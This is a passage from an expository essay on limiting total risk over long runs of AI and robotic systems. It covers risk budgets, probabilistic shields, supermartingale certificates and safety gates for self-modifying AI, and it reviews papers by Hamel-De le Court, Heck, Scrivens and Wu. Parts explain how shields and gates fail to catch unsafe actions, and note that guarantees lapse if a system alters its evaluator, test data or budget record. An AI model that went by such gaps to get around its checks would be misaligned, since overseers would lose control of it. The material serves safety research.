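If p is one in 10,000 and γ is 0.99, the result is 0.99%. The system satisfies a 1% limit, yet it has an even chance of being lost within about 6,900 steps and is certain to be lost eventually. A system that was sure to destroy itself at step 460 would also satisfy the limit, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 1%. Moving γ closer to 1 would rule out certain destruction at step 460, but the limit would still allow it at some later step.

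Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this problem by training their backup policy with "eventual discounting", which starts only after the requirement has been broken. A lost system then receives a penalty of 1 at each step, discounted from the moment of loss, so every loss adds a total penalty of 1/(1 − γ), however late it happens. The average penalty is the total risk multiplied by that constant, so minimising the penalty also minimises the total risk.

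The learned versions of the shield, however, check an action over a finite horizon, between 2 and 20 steps in the small worlds. They assume that if an action's risk reaches the threshold in the long run, it also does so within that horizon. This is reasonable for a car that is too close to a wall to stop, but it fails for a slow hazard. If the backup policy carries a constant risk of one in a million per step, a 20-step look-ahead gives a risk of only 0.002%, although the system is certain to be lost if the backup policy stays in control forever.

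### Limits stated per year

Society usually measures long-running risks by the year, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that safety specifications do the same. The advantage of a yearly limit over a limit per step is that an AI system is not allowed more risk per year if it acts faster. If it takes ten times as many steps in a year, the allowed risk per step falls to about a tenth.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a one-in-10,000 chance per reactor-year as a benchmark for severe damage to a reactor's core. The table shows what a limit of that size, and two others, would permit if a regulator applied them to the permanent loss of a single AI system.

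| Limit per year | Permitted over a century | Years until even odds of loss | Permitted without end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 69 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 6,931 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 693,147 | 100% |

A limit of one in 10,000 a year may be adequate for a system that people will replace within a few decades, as they do with reactors. But if 10,000 systems each ran at that limit, one would be lost every year on average. For a disaster that could happen only once, such as an irreversible loss of control, the limit would have to cover all AI systems together.

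A regulator could also apply the delayed schedule to years instead of steps. With ε at 1% and N at 100, the limit would fall from about one in 10,000 in the first year to about one in 40,000 in the hundredth. The first century would use half of the 1%, leaving the other half for all later centuries.

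## How can each decision take account of risk already run?

A fixed schedule reduces the allowed risk as time passes, whether or not the system has taken any risk. Operators might prefer to base each decision on what has happened so far. Checking each new plan against the limit for the whole run does not achieve this, because each plan then gets the full allowance again, however much risk the system has already taken.

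*Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) gives an example of a robot that knows only roughly where the obstacles are and may follow a path only if the probability of a collision is at most 0.3. The robot chooses a path with a risk of 0.3, nearly all of it from the first obstacle. Once it has passed that obstacle, the rest of the path carries almost no risk, so it switches to a riskier path that again has a risk of 0.3. The robot has obeyed the limit at every moment, yet its total chance of a collision is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. If it kept meeting obstacles and replanning in this way, that chance would approach 1.

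Axelrod and colleagues also describe a robot that tosses a fair coin. On heads it takes a path with a 1.5ε risk of failure, and on tails it takes one with a risk of 0.5ε. Its risk before the toss is the average of the two, ε, so it meets a total limit of ε. But after heads, the robot takes a path whose known risk is 50% over the limit. The total risk also exceeds the limit if the robot replans after tails. Suppose the risky path is allowed on heads only because the robot would take the safe path on tails, but when the coin lands tails, the robot applies a new limit of ε and takes a path with that risk instead. Its total risk, measured before the toss, is then 1.25ε.

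To prevent both problems, Axelrod and colleagues add the collision risk the robot has already run to the risk of the rest of its current plan, and require the sum to stay within ε at all times. In the example with two obstacles, the robot has used all of its 0.3 by the time it passes the first, so it must then take the nearly riskless path. Under this rule, the coin-tossing robot also cannot take the risky path on heads, because the limit has to hold whatever the robot observes. This is stricter than limiting the total risk calculated at the start. A regulator might want the stricter rule if each branch affects different people.

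Recent shields still reset the risk limit at every step. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that estimates the probabilities of each action's outcomes while the agent trains. The shield permits an action if some way of continuing keeps the chance of a violation over the next h steps below a limit. To keep the calculation manageable, it ignores any risk the agent ran before reaching its present state. The agent can also reach a state where no action meets the limit, and the shield then permits any action nearly as safe as the safest one.

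### A home that moves with the rover

Moldovan and Abbeel's work on robots that must keep a way back shows how a renewed allowance can weaken even a careful definition of safety. They suppose that the operators recall an exploring robot at a random time T. The robot's policy is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies:

E[r(S_T)] ≥ δ

Here S_T is the robot's state when it is recalled, and r(S_T) is its chance of getting home from that state. E is the average over the robot's random movements, the recall time and the robot's uncertainty about the world. δ is the required chance of success, such as 0.98, although the symbol often denotes a small number.

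The definition requires one return policy that works well across all the worlds the robot considers possible. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which one of two routes certainly leads back, but the robot can't tell which. A definition that only required a way back to exist would count this as safe. They use another example to show why the definition has to apply to policies rather than to single actions. Two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8, while the other keeps repeating a further action until the robot is certain to be trapped.

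Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. At each step, the robot:

1. updates its beliefs from what it has just seen
2. makes its current state the new home
3. finds the best policy for returning to that home
4. finds the policy that explores most while meeting the safety condition, and takes one action from it

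Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on a simulated rover, using real height measurements from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter a crater and be unable to leave. It explored for 15,000 steps at each of three safety levels, 98%, 90% and 70%. Its uncertainty about the terrain fell by 7,680 at the 98% level and by 35,975 at the 70% level. A rover with no safety condition soon got stuck in a crater and reduced its uncertainty by only 3,214, so caution helped the rover to explore.

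The 98% level covers much less than the whole run. The discount factor was 0.999, which in this model means that a recall has a 0.1% chance of coming at each step and comes after about 1,000 steps on average. If the rover's beliefs about the terrain are sound, the condition guarantees at each step an average chance of at least 98% that the rover could return to its current position from wherever it is when recalled. It doesn't guarantee that the rover could return to its landing site, because the home moves with the rover. A rover stuck at the bottom of a crater can still satisfy the condition, since its home is now in the crater.

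If each step carries the same chance of an irreversible descent, about one in 49,000, the rover satisfies the 98% condition at every step but has a 26% chance of at least one such descent over 15,000 steps. The total risk would be far higher if every plan put its whole 2% risk in the next step and none in later steps. The rover would replan before reaching the risk-free steps, and its chance of completing 15,000 steps without an irreversible descent would be around 10⁻¹³². Nothing suggests that the simulated rover behaved like this, but the 98% condition allows it.

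### Carrying a budget with the state

The remedy is to give the system a risk budget, b, that it carries from one state to the next. The budget is a limit on the probability of loss from now on. The method also uses m(s), the least risk attainable from state s, which is the total risk under the safest possible policy. For a lost state, m is 1. The budget starts at the permitted total risk, which must be at least m of the starting state. Each decision then goes as follows:

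1. The system, in state s with budget b, proposes an action.
2. Before acting, it assigns a budget to every state that might come next. Each budget must be at least the least risk attainable in that state.
3. It averages these budgets, weighting each by the probability of its state. The average must be at most b.
4. It takes the action, observes which state comes next and carries on with the budget it assigned to that state.

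The third step is the condition that stops the allowance from renewing itself:

P(s, a, s₁)b₁ + P(s, a, s₂)b₂ + ⋯ ≤ b

Here P(s, a, s₁) is the probability that action a leads from s to s₁, and b₁ is the budget assigned to s₁. The system can give one outcome a larger budget only by giving another a smaller one, and it has to set these budgets before it knows which outcome will happen. The coin-tossing robot may assign 1.5ε to heads and 0.5ε to tails, but if the coin lands tails, the robot has to keep to 0.5ε.

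The system always has a permitted action. The safest action leads to states whose least attainable risks average exactly m(s). Since b is at least m(s), the system can take that action and assign each next state its least attainable risk.

The proof that the total risk stays within the starting budget is short. Let Bₙ be the budget after n steps. By the third step of the procedure, the budget never rises on average, so the average of Bₙ over all possible runs is at most the starting budget b₀. A lost system has a budget of 1, because its least attainable risk is 1. The runs that are lost by step n therefore contribute their whole probability to the average of Bₙ, and the other runs contribute at least zero. This gives:

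P(lost by step n) ≤ E[Bₙ] ≤ b₀

This holds for every n, so the probability of ever being lost is also at most b₀. The bound applies even if the system has no end date and the risks at different steps are not independent.

### A budget for the booking service

The booking service cannot use this method as it stands, because it is certain to be lost if it runs forever, so its least attainable risk is 1. Suppose the operators can retire the service safely whenever it is Working. The least attainable risk is then 0 in Working and 0.01 in Disturbed, where the best they can do is restore the backup and then retire the service.

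The operators set a total limit of 1%, so the service starts in Working with a budget of 0.01. If it runs for another hour, there are two possible outcomes. It has a 1% chance of moving to Disturbed, which needs a budget of at least 0.01. That uses 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the average, and the most the operators can assign to Working is:

(0.01 − 0.0001)/0.99 = 0.01

After an hour without a disturbance, the service therefore still has its full budget and may run for another hour. It can continue as long as there is no disturbance, whereas a fixed schedule would cut its allowance every hour.

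When a disturbance comes, the service enters Disturbed with a budget of 0.01. The operators restore the backup, which has a 1% chance of ending in Lost. Lost needs a budget of 1, so a 1% chance of it uses up the whole 0.01 and leaves Working with a budget of zero. If the restoration succeeds, the operators have to retire the service at once, because another hour might lead to Disturbed and there is no budget left for that.

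The total risk is exactly 1% because the service goes through only one restoration. To survive k disturbances, it needs a starting budget of 1 − 0.99ᵏ. A budget of 5% allows five restorations and lets the service run for about three weeks on average. The operators can extend that time by making disturbances rarer or restorations more reliable. The budget alone determines only when they stop; it cannot make the service safer.

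Many systems cannot simply stop. Once their budget reaches zero, they can continue only if some policy keeps them in an invariant set.

### Teaching an agent to spend its budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall build this procedure into a shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The agent sees its current budget, which they call a "safety level", along with the ordinary state. At each step it chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and a budget for each state that may follow. The shield allows only choices that meet the two conditions on the budgets. Any standard learning algorithm can then search for the allowed choices that earn the most reward.

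The shield relies on estimates of the least attainable risk in each state. If an estimate is too low, the shield may assign that state a budget that no policy can keep to. Value iteration, the usual method for computing these risks, starts from zero and works upwards, so stopping it early gives an underestimate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a version that also computes an upper bound. The bound must be such that every state has an action whose average bound is no higher than the state's own, so that the shield always has an action to offer.

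They prove that the agent's total risk stays within the limit during and after training, whatever it has learned so far. They also prove that, if the values for the least attainable risks are exact, the best policy available through the shield earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit.

The experiments covered six simulated tasks, including crossing a bridge over lava and a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The permitted risk ranged from 0.1% to 5% per episode, and the shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training. It earned nearly the maximum reward on the bridge and bomb-avoidance tasks. It usually learned a little more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly on the bridges, where it had to learn that the direct route was too dangerous. Two established methods for learning under constraints seemed to learn the safety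 limit but failed to optimise the reward in any of the tasks. No episode lasted more than 1,000 steps, so only the proof supports the guarantee for longer runs. The proof assumes that the shield has access to the probabilities of every transition that matters for safety.

ProSh, a later system (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), uses a learned estimate of future cost instead of assuming that the probabilities are known. The agent again carries a budget and divides it among its possible actions. If its plans would exceed the budget, the shield raises the probability of the action it estimates to be safest, by just enough to bring the average cost back within the budget.

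The guarantee is weaker in two respects. It limits the average discounted cost, not the chance of ever being lost. It also has to allow for errors in the learned estimate. If the estimate is wrong by at most Δ and the discount factor is γ, the average cost can exceed the starting budget by up to:

2Δ/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, this is 200Δ. If a loss counts as a cost of 1, the estimate would have to be accurate to within 0.00005 for every state and action to keep the excess below one percentage point. The excess grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the guarantee is harder to achieve when γ gives the distant future almost full weight.

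In tests on six simulated robot tasks, ProSh kept the average cost within the limit throughout training for a running robot and a hopping one, and after a few steps in two tasks that involved driving in circles. It did less well when robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, though it still came closer to the limit than four of the five other methods. The fifth always stayed within the limit but earned very little reward in those tasks. Each result comes from only three training runs.

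### Budgets for nested requirements

The people running the system may also want to limit the risk in every state it visits, as the nested formulas did, and a single budget is not enough for this. Ohlmann and colleagues give the system one number for each probability operator in the formula. The number is a lower bound on the probability that the operator's property will hold, whereas a budget is an upper bound on risk. The lower bound in one state can be no higher than the average of the lower bounds for the next states. The system also carries a yes-or-no mark for each part of the formula that is true or false of a state, and may mark a probability operator's requirement as met only if its lower bound reaches the threshold. Ohlmann and colleagues prove that if these conditions hold at every step, the system meets all its lower bounds over the whole run.

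The algorithm works for a class of formulas called CPCTL. This class includes requirements such as P≥p[G P≥q[G not lost]], which says that, with probability at least p, the system always has at least a q chance of avoiding loss forever. It doesn't include the original recoverability requirement, P≥p[G P≥q[F home]], because CPCTL has no "eventually" operator (F). The algorithm starts from promises that the system can keep with certainty and repeatedly works out what the system could promise one step earlier. Every promise it finds is achievable. If some policy could meet slightly stricter thresholds, the algorithm finds a policy that meets the required ones.

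A nested requirement can favour a policy with a higher total risk. In one of Ohlmann and colleagues' examples, every state the system visits should have at least a 7/12 chance of avoiding a bad state for ever. The policy with the lowest total risk has a 3/4 chance of avoiding the bad state, but only a 1/2 chance of keeping to states that meet the 7/12 threshold. Another policy has a higher total risk but a 2/3 chance of meeting the threshold throughout, because some of its losses come from states that still met the threshold, and the nested formula penalises those losses less.

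### What a shield cannot know

These budgets require the agent to state in advance how it will divide its allowance. Most shields are meant to work with any agent and use only what has happened so far and the action the agent now proposes. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) examine what such shields can guarantee.

They begin with a popular design called a δ-shield, which blocks an action if it would raise the lowest achievable risk by too much, with δ controlling how large an increase is allowed. In one of their examples, the agent makes two choices in turn and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. At each choice it can take a safe action or one with a 10% risk of immediate loss. The total risk therefore ranges from 10%, if it takes both safe actions, to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, if it takes both risky ones.

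Suppose the limit is 20%. The agent can take one of the risky actions, for a total risk of 19%, but not both. A δ-shield that allows the first risky action also allows the second, because each increases the least attainable risk from 10% to 19% and the shield has no record of the first action when it evaluates the second.

A budget supplies that record. If the agent starts with 0.2 and takes the first risky action, it has to assign a budget of 1 to the outcome of loss, which has a 10% chance. That leaves (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.11, if it survives. The second risky action needs 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the agent takes the safe action first, it keeps the full 0.2 and may then take the risky one.

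For a limit of zero, a shield can keep every agent within the limit and never interfere with an agent that is already safe. It permits exactly the actions that keep the least attainable risk at zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state system for which no shield can do both.

The proof for a limit of 50% again uses the equivalent of a fair coin. After the toss, the agent can choose an action that is completely safe or one that is certain to destroy the system. An agent that chooses the fatal action only on heads, or only on tails, has a total risk of 50% and meets the limit. An agent that chooses it whichever way the coin lands has a total risk of 100%.

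Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent proposes the fatal action. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done on tails. If it blocks the action, it interferes with the agent that is dangerous only on heads, which was safe. If it permits the action, it must block the fatal action on tails, or the agent that is dangerous on both sides will get through. But then it interferes with the agent that is dangerous only on tails, which was also safe. So every shield either interferes with a safe agent or lets the unsafe one through.

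The theorem is consistent with Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' result that their shield preserves the best policy. Their agent announces one budget for heads and another for tails before the toss, and the shield in Heck and colleagues' proof lacks this information.

Without that information, a shield has to assume something about the branches it can't see. Heck and colleagues offer two natural assumptions:

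- An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have made the safest choices elsewhere. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken along the observed path, weighting each step by the probability of getting that far, and intervenes when the sum exceeds the limit minus the least attainable risk. It never interferes with a safe agent, but it lets the fatal action through on both heads and tails.
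- A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have made the worst choices elsewhere. It permits a risky action only once the agent has been careful enough along the observed path to make up for them. It always keeps the total risk within the limit, but it may block a safe agent. In the coin example it blocks the fatal action on both sides.

In the example with two choices and a limit of 20%, suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the first risky action. The optimistic shield starts from the lowest attainable risk of 10%, which is 10 percentage points below the limit. The coin toss adds 4.5 points on average, so the shield permits it. The pessimistic shield starts from the worst case of 27.1%, which must fall by 7.1 points to meet the limit. The coin toss lowers it by only 4.05 points on average, so the shield blocks it. In the experiments, the pessimistic shield was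 about as restrictive as a classical one, which permits only the safest actions.

Some safe shields lie between these two extremes and permit as much as they can without becoming unsafe. In the coin example, one such shield permits the fatal action only on heads, and another permits it only on tails. Heck and colleagues build such shields from records of what agents have tried to do. They start with a classical shield and add one permitted choice at a time, as long as the worst agent the enlarged shield would allow still stays within the limit.

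In the online version of the shield, these additions take effect only between episodes, so an unfamiliar risky choice is blocked in the current episode and may be permitted from the next one on. Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield in the middle of an episode, though quicker, can be unsafe. In the coin example, a shield that updates after the toss would permit the fatal action on heads, because nothing is yet permitted on tails. If the coin landed tails instead, it would permit the action there for the same reason. Each update is safe by itself, but the total risk is 100%, which is the same problem as with the renewed allowance.

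They tested the shields on four simulated tasks. The table gives results for an agent that seeks reward and ignores safety. Each entry shows the probability of reaching a bad state and then the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. The δ-shield here limits the absolute increase in risk.

| Task and limit | No shield | δ-shield | Classical shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
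| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 47.9%, all | 0%, 77% | 1.0%, 79% |
| Small drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 24.0%, all | 0%, 21% | 16.0%, 54% |
| Large drone delivery, 5% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 0%, 16% | 5.0%, 25% |

In these cases the δ-shield either did nothing or was as strict as the classical shield. The online shield stayed within the risk limit and permitted more actions than the classical one, although the gain was small in the power management task. But its guarantee covers only one episode, and the risk allowance resets when the next one begins. To limit total risk, operators would have to treat the system's whole life as a single episode.

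### A certificate for the whole run

The proof for budgets also works without an agent that keeps accounts. Suppose someone can find a function V that gives every state a number of at least zero, gives every lost state at least 1, and satisfies this condition in every state s:

average of V(next state) ≤ V(s)

The value of V then forms a nonnegative supermartingale as the system runs. This is like the martingales in the earlier proofs, except that its average can fall as well as stay the same. Ville's inequality (1939) implies that if V starts at V₀, its chance of ever reaching 1 is at most V₀. The total risk is therefore also at most V₀.

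We can prove the inequality by stopping the sequence as soon as it reaches 1. Its average after n steps is still at most V₀. Each run that has stopped by then has a value of at least 1, so together these runs contribute at least their total probability to that average. The chance of stopping by step n is therefore at most V₀. This holds for every n, so the chance of ever stopping is also at most V₀.

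V is a certificate, which can be much easier to check than to find. The safety margin from the gambler's ruin problem has a simple one. If the margin grows by one with probability 0.6 and shrinks by one otherwise, let V(i) = (2/3)ⁱ for a margin of i. A lost system has a margin of zero, so V is 1 there. For any other margin, the average after one step is:

0.6 × (2/3)ⁱ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ⁱ⁻¹ = (2/3)ⁱ × (0.4 + 0.6) = (2/3)ⁱ

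The condition holds with equality, and a system with a margin of 10 has a total risk of at most (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, as before. The same certificate works if the chance of growth is higher than 0.6, so an engineer needs only a reliable lower bound on that chance.

For the original booking service, which never retires, no certificate can start below 1. The condition in Working requires V(Working) to be at least V(Disturbed). The condition in Disturbed requires V(Disturbed) to be at least 0.99 V(Working) + 0.01. Both conditions can hold only if V is at least 1 in both states.

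An engineer who can't find a certificate might relax the condition and let V rise on average by up to a small number c at each step:

average of V(next state) ≤ V(s) + c

The chance of loss within n steps is then at most V₀ + cn. If we add c to V for each step remaining before step n, the added amount falls by c at each step, which cancels the permitted rise in V. The sum is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at V₀ + cn, and Ville's inequality gives the bound.

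The booking service has a certificate of this kind. Let c be 1/10,100, and let V be 0 in Working, 0.01 − c in Disturbed and 1 in Lost. Starting from Working, the chance of loss within n hours is at most n/10,100. This proves that the risk stays within 1% for 101 hours, one hour less than the true figure. After 10,100 hours, the average life of the service, the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the risk.

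No proof could show that the relaxed condition limits the total risk of an endless run. A system with a constant risk of c per step satisfies the condition, with V equal to 0 until the system is lost, yet it is certain to be lost eventually. For the total risk to be limited, the permitted rises must have a finite sum, as in a fixed schedule. The total risk is then at most V₀ plus that sum.

A small error in the model has the same effect as permitting the average of V to rise at each step. If V never exceeds 1, a hazard that the model omits can raise that average by at most the hazard's probability at each step. As with the one-in-a-trillion hazard earlier, this barely changes the limit on total risk for a finite run, but it leaves no limit below 1 for an endless run.

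## Can a system keep working and improving while its allowed risk shrinks?

A schedule that limits total risk can also end useful work. Suppose that every useful action carries a risk of at least one in a million. If the allowed risks over an endless run add up to 1%, the system can take at most 10,000 such actions, however the operators divide up the allowance. After that, it can take only actions with a risk below one in a million, which by assumption are not useful. To keep working forever within a fixed limit, a system has to make its useful actions safer as fast as the allowance shrinks.

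This is hardest for an AI system that modifies itself, because a bad modification may damage the parts that would notice and repair it.

### A billion self-modifications

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, argued in online discussions in the early 2010s that small risks of this kind add up to near-certain failure. If every self-modification carries an independent chance of corrupting the system's goals, some corruption is practically certain across a billion modifications. To keep the total risk at 1%, the chance per modification would have to be about one in 100 billion.

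In an essay from around 2006, Yudkowsky suggested using formal proof to keep risk from building up over many modifications. Chip designers were already using computer-checked proofs because they can't patch a chip after making it, and a valid proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with ten. If an AI system proved every modification safe from the same axioms, the main remaining doubt would be whether the axioms fit the world. Every modification would share that doubt, so it would not grow as modifications were added.

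The approach has its own difficulty. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve further agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The obvious way of formalising this runs into Löb's theorem, a result in logic which implies that a consistent proof system of the relevant kind can't prove that whatever it proves is true. An agent that demanded such a proof could approve only successors with weaker proof systems than its own, so each generation would be able to prove less than the last.

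Critics of the original argument pointed out that the risk doesn't have to be negligible from the start. If the risk from successive modifications is 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total is just over 1.1%. They also doubted that the failures would be independent. A badly flawed design would probably fail within the first few modifications, so the absence of early failures is evidence against a large flaw, but only weak evidence against one that rarely causes failure. Both objections seem right to me, but neither explains what would make the risk keep falling.

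### What a safety gate has to achieve

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, turns the problem into a question about gates. At each step, the system proposes a change to its own parameters, and a gate accepts or rejects it. Let fₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is unsafe, and tₙ the chance that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

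- f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + ⋯ is finite
- t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + ⋯ is infinite

The condition on fₙ limits false acceptances, and the condition on tₙ excludes gates that stay safe by rejecting almost everything. If the sum of the tₙ were finite, the gate would accept only finitely many improvements, by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, and the system would stop changing.

Many gates are classifiers, which measure some features of a proposal and use them to judge whether it is safe. Scrivens assumes that any features a safe proposal might have could also belong to an unsafe one. A classifier can then reduce fₙ only by also rejecting safe proposals.

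For features x, let L(x) be the number of times more common x is among safe proposals than among unsafe ones. The chance t of accepting a safe proposal is the average, over unsafe proposals, of L(x) for those that the gate accepts and 0 for the rest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product, and here it gives:

t ≤ √(average of L²) × √f

Hölder's inequality, which is more general, gives t ≤ C × f^β, where β can be any number between 0 and 1 for which the constant C is finite. For example, suppose each proposal has a single score, and the scores of safe and unsafe proposals follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. Then t is at most 1.65 × f^(1/2), and also at most 2.72 × f^(2/3).

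Now let the false-acceptance rate follow a power law, fₙ = 0.01/n². The inequality with β = 2/3 gives:

tₙ ≤ 2.72 × (0.01/n²)^(2/3) ≈ 0.126/n^(4/3)

These limits add up to about 0.45, so even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than one on average over the endless run. The sum is also finite for any power law c/nᵖ with p above 1, provided that C is finite for some β above 1/p, because the limits on tₙ then shrink like 1/n raised to a power above 1.

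The proof fails for schedules that shrink more slowly and still have a finite sum, such as one proportional to 1/(n(log n)²), as Scrivens acknowledges. In the bell-curve example, the conclusion fails too. The best classifier's tₙ exceeds fₙ by a factor that grows roughly like e^√(2 log n), which eventually outgrows (log n)². The sum of the tₙ is therefore infinite, so the classifier meets both conditions. A classifier can therefore sometimes let a system improve forever at limited risk.

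It would be extremely slow, though. For a finite run of N proposals whose false-acceptance rates add up to B, the best plan is to give each proposal an equal share, B/N. The table shows how many proposals the best classifier would then accept on average in the bell-curve example if all N were safe. The figures for B = 1 are Scrivens's, and those for B = 0.01 come from the same formula. The last column is for a verifier, a gate that accepts only proposals it can prove safe. Scrivens assumes it can prove this for half of the safe proposals.

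| Proposals | Classifier, B = 1 | Classifier, B = 0.01 | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.3 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 0.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 2.0 | 500,000 |

### How much risk the conditions allow

A finite sum of false-acceptance rates guarantees only a nonzero chance that the system stays safe, provided that no single rate is 1. Scrivens calls such a system "almost surely safe", which in probability theory means safe with probability 1. But a gate that accepts an unsafe first proposal with probability 0.99 and never errs again has a finite sum, and if that first proposal is unsafe, the system has a 1% chance of staying safe. The figure of 87 also assumes a generous risk budget, B = 1. If the gate spread that budget over a million proposals, all of them unsafe, it would have only a 37% chance of rejecting them all. To keep the total risk at 1% in that case, B has to be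 about 0.01, and the classifier then accepts two safe proposals in a million instead of 87.

However, fₙ overstates the risk when most proposals are safe, because it applies only to unsafe ones. If one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, the chance of accepting an unsafe change at step n is fₙ/1,000, so a 1% limit on total risk allows B to be as high as 10. In the bell-curve example, the classifier could then accept about 550 safe changes in a million proposals instead of two.

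The risks of a classifier with a constant error rate still add up to infinity in an endless run, because an infinite sum divided by 1,000 is infinite. But if the share of unsafe proposals fell fast enough to have a finite sum, even a gate that accepted every proposal could have a positive chance of never accepting an unsafe one. So we can't judge how risky self-improvement is from a gate's error rates without some knowledge of the system that makes the proposals.

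### Eighteen classifiers and a verifier

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested the theory on a 240-parameter neural network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. Random changes made a safe controller unsafe about 81% of the time. None of the 18 classifiers tested met both conditions. One that stayed fixed for 500 steps had an average false-acceptance rate of 37%. Another, which Scrivens retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. A deep network that classified its training examples perfectly still accumulated a false-acceptance total of 52.

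These failures are weaker evidence for the theorem than their number suggests. The theorem concerns classifiers that become stricter over time, but most of these kept a fixed threshold and had a roughly constant error rate, so their false acceptances would add up without limit even if the theorem were false. Scrivens's theoretical paper tests the theorem more directly. It compares trained classifiers with the inequality in 72 combinations of method, error rate and separation, and none exceeded its bound.

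The verifier in these experiments starts from a controller that has passed a safety check and never comes closer than some distance m to an obstacle. If a change of size d in the parameters can shift the robot's path by at most L × d, then any change smaller than m/L is safe, so the verifier only has to measure the size of the change. On the small controller, m was 0.326 and L was about 44.6, which allowed changes of up to 0.0073. The verifier accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe.

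However, those changes were about 30 times smaller than those given to the classifiers. When Scrivens gave the verifier changes of the larger size, it stayed safe by rejecting all of them over 200 steps.

Counting acceptances also exaggerates what the verifier achieves. All the accepted controllers lie within a small ball around the original, so the system could make infinitely many permitted changes without getting much better. In one test, a search for better controllers used 95% of the ball's radius and improved performance by about 3%.

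To go further, the system has to run the computationally demanding safety check on a new controller and draw a new ball around it. Over ten successive balls, the small controller's performance rose by about 10%, but in the run that Scrivens describes in detail, the distance to the nearest obstacle fell from 0.357 to 0.050. For a simulated robot arm, the safety margin grew when there were no obstacles but nearly vanished when obstacles were added. In one of five trials with obstacles, the gate accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. A true proof would have prevented these errors, but L was an estimate multiplied by 2.5 for safety.

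The experiments with language models show a different limit, which is that a narrow safety test can miss violations. Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (7.6 billion parameters) for 200 steps. The quick check accepted 158 of them, and the other 42 went to a safety test of ten adversarial prompts, which rejected none. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, the wider test rejected 20 of 49 versions, and the final model failed it. Scrivens treats the similar acceptance rates in the two runs as evidence that the method works with any test. But the ten-prompt run reported no violations partly because its prompts didn't cover most of them.

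A sound proof has an error rate of zero only for the property it proves and only in the situations its model covers. For the small controller, those situations were 100 fixed pairs of starting points and targets in a simulation. A hazard outside the model adds the same risk whether the gate uses a classifier or a verifier.

### A lifetime budget for mistakes

A system can divide its total allowed risk among statistical tests, which are less demanding than proofs. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test that compares each proposed version with the current one.

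The kth test may accept a version that is no better with probability at most αₖ, and the αₖ must add up to no more than the lifetime limit, for example 5%. One suitable choice is αₖ = 0.05/(k(k+1)), which has the same shape as the schedules for an endless run. By the union bound, the chance of ever accepting a version that is no better is then at most 5%. Failed tests also count towards k, and the count must not restart.

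Each test keeps a running score that starts at 1. For every test case, let X be the new version's result minus the current version's, on a scale from −1 to 1. The test multiplies the score by 1 + λX, where λ is a fraction chosen in advance, such as 0.2. The gate accepts the new version if the score reaches 1/αₖ, which is 40 for the first attempt and 2,200 for the tenth. If the new version is no better than the current one, the score does not rise on average, and by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 1/αₖ is at most αₖ.

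The guarantee does not ensure permanent safety, because a version can be better on average and still carry a small risk of disaster. Wu, Yin and colleagues point out that their result does not limit catastrophic losses. The guarantee also requires that the system not alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget, so it does not cover the systems Yudkowsky worried about, which can rewrite everything, including the part that judges the rewrites.

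One experiment started with a program for calculating areas under curves and let it adjust its own precision over 40 rounds. When changes only had to pass a quick screening, 76.5% of 2,000 runs accepted at least one that made the program worse. With the lifetime budget, none did. The budget also raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it required about nine times as many comparisons. A plain 5% limit on each test also produced no errors, needed fewer comparisons than the budget and did very slightly better.

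In a second experiment, with invented gains and losses, the lifetime budget greatly reduced improvement. When the larger improvements were worth 0.1 each and earlier success did not affect later proposals, the budget cut the average number of useful changes per run from 1.3 to 0.3 and the total gain by about three quarters. It also cut the share of runs with any mistaken acceptance from 3.95% to 0.15%, but nearly all the mistakes it prevented were harmless changes that had no effect.

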